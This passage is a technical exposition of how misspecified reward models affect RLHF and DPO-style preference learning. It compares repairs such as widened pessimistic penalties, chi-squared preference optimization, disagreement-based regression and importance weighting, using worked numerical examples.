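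AuxDPO was tested against DPO on three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, the model trained with AuxDPO more often scored the preferred answer above the rejected one. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on general preference data and then wrote its own answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Its accuracy was 39% with AuxDPO, 27% with DPO and 25% with neither. AuxDPO's advantage tended to be large when few parameters were trainable, as the misspecification account predicts. However, none of the tests measured how far the true reward was from the model's implicit rewards, so part of the gain may come from the extra variables acting as a regularizer.

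### When no reward explains the choices

All of this assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, under which the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. Even occasional random choices by annotators break this rule. Suppose annotators choose at random 10% of the time and otherwise follow Bradley-Terry. Four responses A, B, C and D have true rewards of 6, 5, 3 and 0, and the data compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D.

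The observed log-odds are 2.90 for A over D, 1.68 for B over C and 2.28 for C over D. An unrestricted reward model fits all three exactly. It puts A 2.90 above D and B 1.68 + 2.28 = 3.96 above D, so it ranks B first, with a regret of 1. Random clicks shrink the large difference between A and D proportionally more than the two smaller differences that add up to B's lead over D. More comparisons of the same pairs wouldn't help, but comparing all six pairs equally often would restore the right order.

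Cyclic preferences are harder to deal with, and they can arise even when each person follows Bradley-Terry. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, with rewards of 3, 0 and −3 from first to last. In the pooled data, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 64% of the time. No reward function can reproduce this cycle. The log-odds around it add up to 1.67, while the differences in any reward add up to zero, so any reward must get the log-odds of at least one pair wrong by 0.56 or more.

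Maximum likelihood still converges to the reward that best fits the compared pairs. If all pairs are equally common, that reward scores the three responses equally. If nobody compares C with A, it ranks A first and predicts that A beats C 75% of the time, when the true figure is 36%. Omitting a different pair would put a different response first. A larger network doesn't help, because the error comes from using a single reward.

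If the data record who made each choice, a personalized model can remove this cycle. The three groups' rewards form a rank-2 matrix, but LoRe would need three basis rewards because its weights must be nonnegative and sum to 1. Separating users does not remove a cycle within one person's own choices.

Regret measured by a true reward is then undefined, and the learner needs another goal. One candidate is a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every alternative. By the minimax theorem, such a policy always exists if it may randomize. In the cyclic example, it gives each response a third of the time, whereas any fixed response loses 64% of its comparisons with one of the others. Finding such a policy requires estimating win probabilities for pairs of responses, and the function class used for those probabilities can also be misspecified.

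## Which repairs restore a guarantee, and what each requires

When the true reward is outside the span, pessimism no longer controls the error on the policy the learner chooses. Repairs can restore that control by enlarging the penalty, keeping the policy close to the data, or changing the fit, the data or the reward class. Each option replaces the realizability assumption with a different one.

### Adding a known error to the penalty

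The simplest repair keeps the linear fit and subtracts more. Let w be the difference between a policy's average features and those of a reference policy whose value counts as zero. Noise shifts the policy's estimated advantage by at most ρ‖w‖, and approximation error adds at most 2ε(1 + ‖w‖), the earlier bound for logged comparisons. The learner therefore ranks policies by

estimated advantage − ρ‖w‖ − 2ε(1 + ‖w‖).

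This penalty is at least as large as the error for every policy, so the earlier proof applies again, and regret against any comparator is at most twice the comparator's penalty. The bound can still be weak. With ε = 0.01 and a comparator of norm 64 (√d for d = 4,096), the misspecification part alone is 2.6 on the log-odds scale.

In the length example, ε is 1 and the penalty on length 6 relative to length 2 is about 7.7, far more than length 6's estimated advantage of 2. The wider set prevents the bad answer by keeping the learner at its reference. If the reference is length 2, the learner has no regret. If it is length 0, every other length gets a negative score, and the learner has a regret of 1.

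The repair requires an upper bound on ε, which the learner can't get from the comparisons. A straight line fits the rewards of lengths 0, 1 and 2 to within 0.125, so a learner that estimated ε from those lengths would use 0.125. The penalty on length 6 would then be about 1, and the learner would choose that length, with a regret of 4. Latham and Moharrami note that their safety certificate can work with other bounded reward models given a suitable uniform error bound, but obtaining that bound is the hard part.

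### Penalizing responses that are rare in the data

Another repair uses response probabilities instead of features to measure distance from the data. Lee and colleagues prove such a guarantee in an appendix. Let e be the fitted reward's error, r̂ − r*, minus its average over the data policy's responses to the same prompt. Subtracting this average does not change the ranking of responses. The root-mean-square size of e under the data policy is η.

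For any policy π, the average of e under π equals the average under the data policy of (ratio) · e, where ratio means π(y | x)/π_data(y | x). Since e averages to zero for every prompt, (ratio − 1) can replace the ratio. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|average of e under π| ≤ √(average of (ratio − 1)²) · η = √(C(π) − 1) · η.

The last step holds because the ratio has mean 1 and mean square C(π). The learner chooses the policy with the highest

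estimated value − η√(C(π) − 1).

With this penalty, the error on the chosen policy is again at most zero in the three-part split of regret. The error on the comparator is at most its own penalty plus an equal amount of estimation error. So if C is the comparator's response coverage,

regret ≤ 2√(C − 1) · η.

Lee and colleagues state this for policies that give one fixed response to each prompt, but the same steps work for policies that randomize. Without the penalty, their bound for the greedy policy replaces C with a number that measures coverage of every response that ranks first under some reward in the class, and that number is infinite in the length example.

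The proof does not require the reward to be in the class. η accounts for misspecification, and for pointwise least squares it includes the average error ε_avg. For a comparator with C = 100 and η = 0.03, the bound is about 0.6. More data reduces the bound only until η falls to the approximation error that remains in the fit.

The learner must know the data policy's probabilities and an upper bound on η. Lee and colleagues note that a worst-case bound on the approximation error can be too loose to help. Held-out numerical scores can give a more useful bound. Half the mean squared error on score differences estimates η² plus the noise variance, so it tends to overestimate η². Win-or-lose comparisons are less informative about large errors.

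In the length example, η is about 0.12 with unlimited data. Length 2 has C = 3 and a penalty of about 0.17, while length 6 has an infinite penalty. The learner picks length 2, and it would also do so under the alternative reward r₂, which makes length 6 excellent but gives the same comparison data.

| Method in the length example | Answer | Regret if length 6 is bad (r₁) | Regret if length 6 is good (r₂) |
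|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pessimism, n = 10,000 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Penalty widened with ε = 1, reference length 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Penalty widened with ε = 1, reference length 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Response-space penalty | 2 | 0 | 4 |

A response-space penalty can rule out the best response even when the reward is linear. In the earlier example with four responses, the best one, a₄, was never compared. Linear pessimism still found it, but a response-space penalty excludes it, leaving a regret of at least 0.1 however many comparisons there are.

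### Chi-squared preference optimization

A square root of C(π) is awkward to optimize, but a penalty proportional to C(π) gives nearly the same protection. The learner maximizes the estimated value minus β · C(π). Because η√(C(π) − 1) never exceeds β(C(π) − 1) + η²/(4β), the same split gives

regret ≤ η√(C − 1) + β(C − 1) + η²/(4β).

Choosing β = η/(2√(C − 1)) restores the bound 2√(C − 1) · η. C(π) is, up to scale and a constant, the chi-squared divergence of π from the data policy, which is why the method is called chi-squared regularization.

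Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turned this into a variant of DPO called χPO. Where DPO uses β · log(ratio) as the implicit reward, with the ratio taken to the reference policy, χPO uses

β · (ratio + log(ratio)).

The extra term comes from the chi-squared penalty, and the logarithm comes from a KL penalty. χPO keeps the KL penalty because a policy regularized only by chi-squared can give some responses zero probability, and the rearrangement behind DPO then fails. χPO also clips the difference in implicit reward between two responses so that very large ratios can't dominate the fit.

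The new link limits how far the policy can move. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the combined penalty can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of 9, compared with about 22,000 under a KL penalty alone.

With a suitable β, Huang and colleagues' 2024 theorem bounds regret against any chosen comparator by a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √(C · log(N/δ)/n).

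Here R is the largest possible reward, V bounds the differences in implicit reward, and N is the number of policies in the class. The best β depends on the comparator's coverage, and they know of no way to choose it from the data. Setting β proportional to 1/√n works for all comparators at once, but replaces √C with C. The factor e^(2R), about 400 for R = 3, comes from the flatness of the logistic function.

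The theorem requires the policy class to contain the best policy under the combined penalty and the true reward. Huang and colleagues note that this is equivalent to realizability of the reward, so χPO's published guarantee doesn't cover misspecification. The two-step version fits a reward first, and its bound includes the term η²/(4β). Under realizability, η shrinks like 1/√n, so β can shrink at the same rate. But η levels off when the reward class is misspecified, so shrinking β at that rate makes the term grow and leaves the penalty too weak as data accumulate.

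In the earlier example with a rare overrated type of response and a more common good one, chi-squared regularization with β = 0.003 reaches a true reward of 0.42, while best-of-N reaches at most 0.36 and KL regularization at most 0.07. But the true reward under chi-squared regularization falls to 0.23 at β = 0.0005, and at β = 0.00025 the policy gives only overrated responses.

The new link also doesn't help a policy class that can't express the reward. In the three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues, with β = 1 and only first-against-third comparisons, χPO ends with an average true reward of 0.89. DPO gets 0.85 and the untrained policy 1.00. (Those data also violate the theorem's assumption that both responses are samples from the reference policy.)

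Adding an imitation term to DPO is a more common way to keep a policy near its data. Huang and colleagues prove that this doesn't give a guarantee based only on the comparator's coverage unless the policy class is convex, an assumption they consider unrealistic for language models. They also prove that no method can give such a guarantee for general preferences, which can be cyclic.

### Disagreement-based regression

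The repairs so far limit the policy's exposure to errors in the fitted reward. Fitting the reward differently can instead spread those errors more evenly. Suppose a class contains two reward functions. One is wrong by 0.05 on every response. The other is exactly right on 99% of the data and wrong by 0.49 on the remaining 1%. Their mean squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.0024, so least squares picks the second. For a policy that gives only the rare responses, the squared error is then 0.24, about 96 times what it would be with the first function.

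Amortila and colleagues prove that this is close to the worst case. If no response is more than M times as common under the new policy as in the data, least squares can have a squared error of nearly M · ε² on that policy, even with unlimited data. Their alternative, disagreement-based regression, compares each candidate f with every other candidate g, but only on data points where the predictions of f and g differ by at least a threshold τ. On those points it computes f's squared error minus g's. It scores f by the largest such difference over all g, then picks the candidate with the lowest score.

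In the example, ε = 0.05 and τ = 3ε = 0.15. The two functions differ by only 0.05 on the common responses, which is less than τ, so the method excludes those responses and compares the functions on the rare ones, where the first is clearly better.

The general argument is similar. Let f̄ be a function within ε of the true reward everywhere. Wherever a rival differs from f̄ by at least 2ε, the rival's error is at least ε, so f̄ is at least as accurate there. With unlimited data f̄ therefore never loses to a rival, and the winning function can differ from f̄ by τ or more only on a negligible share of the data. Its error is then below τ + ε = 4ε almost everywhere. With finite data and N functions in the class, the squared error under the new policy is at most

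17ε² + (a constant) · M · log(N/δ)/n.

The probability ratio M multiplies only the sampling term. The learner may choose the new policy after seeing the fit. If it maximizes the fitted reward over all policies with ratios of at most M, its regret against the best of them is at most 2√17 · ε, or about 8.2ε, plus sampling error.

The theorem assumes a finite class, bounded rewards, numerical scores and a finite M, so it gives no guarantee for length 6. The threshold must be at least 3ε, although an extension of the method can choose it from the data. Computation is the larger obstacle. The filter makes the objective discontinuous, and Amortila and colleagues don't expect the method to be tractable as stated.

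Lee and colleagues explain that this result is consistent with the lower bound of order √C · ε_avg that they prove for every learner, because the two results use different errors. In their hard problem the whole misfit is on rare responses, which makes the uniform error ε equal to √(2C) times the average error. The unavoidable regret is therefore of order ε, and disagreement-based regression would only avoid multiplying ε again. Good feature coverage isn't enough for disagreement-based regression either. Amortila and colleagues point out that amplification is unavoidable when features are the only measure of coverage, because the construction with nearly orthogonal features then applies.

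### Estimating value without a reward model

A learner with numerical scores can avoid the reward class altogether. Importance weighting multiplies each observed score by the probability ratio between the new policy and the data policy, then averages the results. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe the method and note its industrial use in contextual bandits. For a fixed policy in a one-step problem, its error is of order

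R · √(M · log(1/δ)/n),

where R is the largest possible score and M the largest ratio. Searching over a class of policies adds the logarithm of its size. There is no approximation term for the reward, but the best policy in the class may be poor, and a response missing from the data still gets no estimate.

When the data contain comparisons instead of scores, the same weighting can estimate how often a policy's responses would beat the data policy's, without assuming a reward class or Bradley-Terry. But a policy can win most comparisons and still lower the average reward. Under Bradley-Terry, for example, a policy that raises the reward by 3 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 6 on the rest wins 57% of comparisons, yet its average reward is 0.6 lower.

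### Comparing the new policy's own responses

Collecting comparisons of the new policy's responses addresses the cause of the problem directly. Huang and colleagues cite several 2024 studies in which such feedback reduced overoptimization, but they call collecting it costly and impractical in many settings.

But new comparisons also change the target of the fit, which is why the length example cycled when each round used only its own comparisons. Keeping the earlier data doesn't solve this. Suppose each round still compares the learner's current answer with length 2, but adds the results to all earlier data before refitting by least squares. Each comparison of length 6 pushes the slope down eight times as hard as a comparison of length 0 pushes it up. Over time the slope stays near zero, and the learner answers with length 0 eight times for every time it answers with length 6. Its average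 regret is 1.33, which is better than 4, but it never chooses length 2.

Guarantees for learners that collect their own data have a similar limit. Amortila and colleagues use disagreement-based regression in GOLF, an existing online algorithm, and avoid amplification if a single distribution covers every policy the class can produce. But a misspecification term remains, as in the 2026 analysis of online KL-regularized learning described earlier.

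Fresh comparisons are more reliable as a test than as training data. Length 6 beats length 2 only 2% of the time, so 20 direct comparisons would almost certainly reveal the mistake, whatever the reward class. The learner could then keep the old policy, but the test would not show how to find a better one.

### Richer reward classes

In the length example, adding features repairs misspecification up to a point. With x² as a second feature, the class contains the true reward x − x²/4, and comparisons between lengths 0, 1 and 2 determine it. But the norm of the difference between lengths 6 and 2 rises from 2.8 to 29.5, so noise in the same comparisons affects the estimated reward difference between those two lengths about ten times as much. Adding x³ as a third feature makes the norm infinite.

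Under r₂, which contains a cubic term, the quadratic class fits every comparison perfectly, but its estimate of the reward difference between lengths 6 and 2 is off by 8. The cubic class contains both r₁ and r₂, and its norm is correctly infinite because the data are consistent with both. A pessimistic algorithm then rejects length 6, just as it would with a response-space penalty. Enlarging the class removes the misspecification but also the ability to extrapolate.

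For responses that the data cover, adding features can reduce approximation error but increases sampling error. A linear fit with d features to n scores of noise variance 1 has a squared error of roughly ε_avg² + d/n. At n = 100,000, going from 4,096 to 12,288 features raises d/n from 0.04 to 0.12, so the total error falls only if ε_avg² drops by more than 0.08.

The available guarantees for neural reward models depend on realizability and an exact maximum of the likelihood. Theorems for general classes, such as those of Zhan and colleagues and for χPO, can include neural networks, but only under these assumptions. A bound based on N, the number of distinct networks in the class, is also too loose to be useful. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, log N can be as large as 89 billion, in which case √(log N/n) stays above 1 until n, the number of comparisons, reaches 89 billion. More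 refined measures of complexity can be much smaller, but they have to be established for the model in question. Latham and Moharrami caution that the linear confidence bound doesn't automatically extend to a network whose features are trained jointly with its head.

Amortila and colleagues see a reason for optimism about the uniform error in the fact that approximation theorems for neural networks usually bound it. These theorems require assumptions about the target function, such as smoothness, so using them would also require evidence that human preferences satisfy those assumptions.

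### When the data are good enough to make up for a wrong reward

Pessimism can succeed even with a reward unrelated to the task. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline algorithms on standard control datasets after replacing every reward with zero, a random number or the negative of the true reward. When a simulated robot had to hop forward without falling, the resulting policies often did much better than the policy that collected the data, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward. They found similar effects with several algorithms across dozens of datasets.

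Li and colleagues explain that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximizes the reward it is given while staying within the states and actions in the data. If every policy that stays within them is good, it hardly matters which one the learner picks. They call such data positively biased. Their theorem bounds regret under the true reward when the learner is trained on any reward in a class, even if the class doesn't contain the true one, provided the data have this bias for the whole class and include everything the best policy does.

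Li and colleagues show that in tasks with many steps, a pessimistic learner can do more than imitate its data. In a grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid, they cut recordings short when the agent touched lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A policy that copied individual actions failed. The pessimistic learner treated the end of a recording as the worst outcome, so it favored paths that could continue, and these led to the key.

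One-step RLHF has no such paths, so there the objection is largely right. With a reward of zero, a response-space penalty returns exactly the data policy, which has a regret of 0.42 in the length example. Imitating only the preferred response in each comparison would reduce that to 0.29 without any reward model. Ordinary preference data contain rejected responses as well as preferred ones, so staying within the data guarantees little. If the data contain lengths 0, 1 and 2, a wrong reward can cause a loss of at most 1, but adding length 6 allows a loss of 4.

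Li and colleagues also conclude that broader data improve the best policy available under the true reward, but can make the learner more sensitive to errors in the reward. They warn that if the data are biased against what the user wants, even the correct reward won't produce the right behaviour. To separate these effects, they recommend also training each algorithm on deliberately wrong rewards. If an RLHF policy trained on shuffled preference labels does about as well as one trained on the real labels, the policy's quality comes from the data and the penalty, and the reward model has contributed little.
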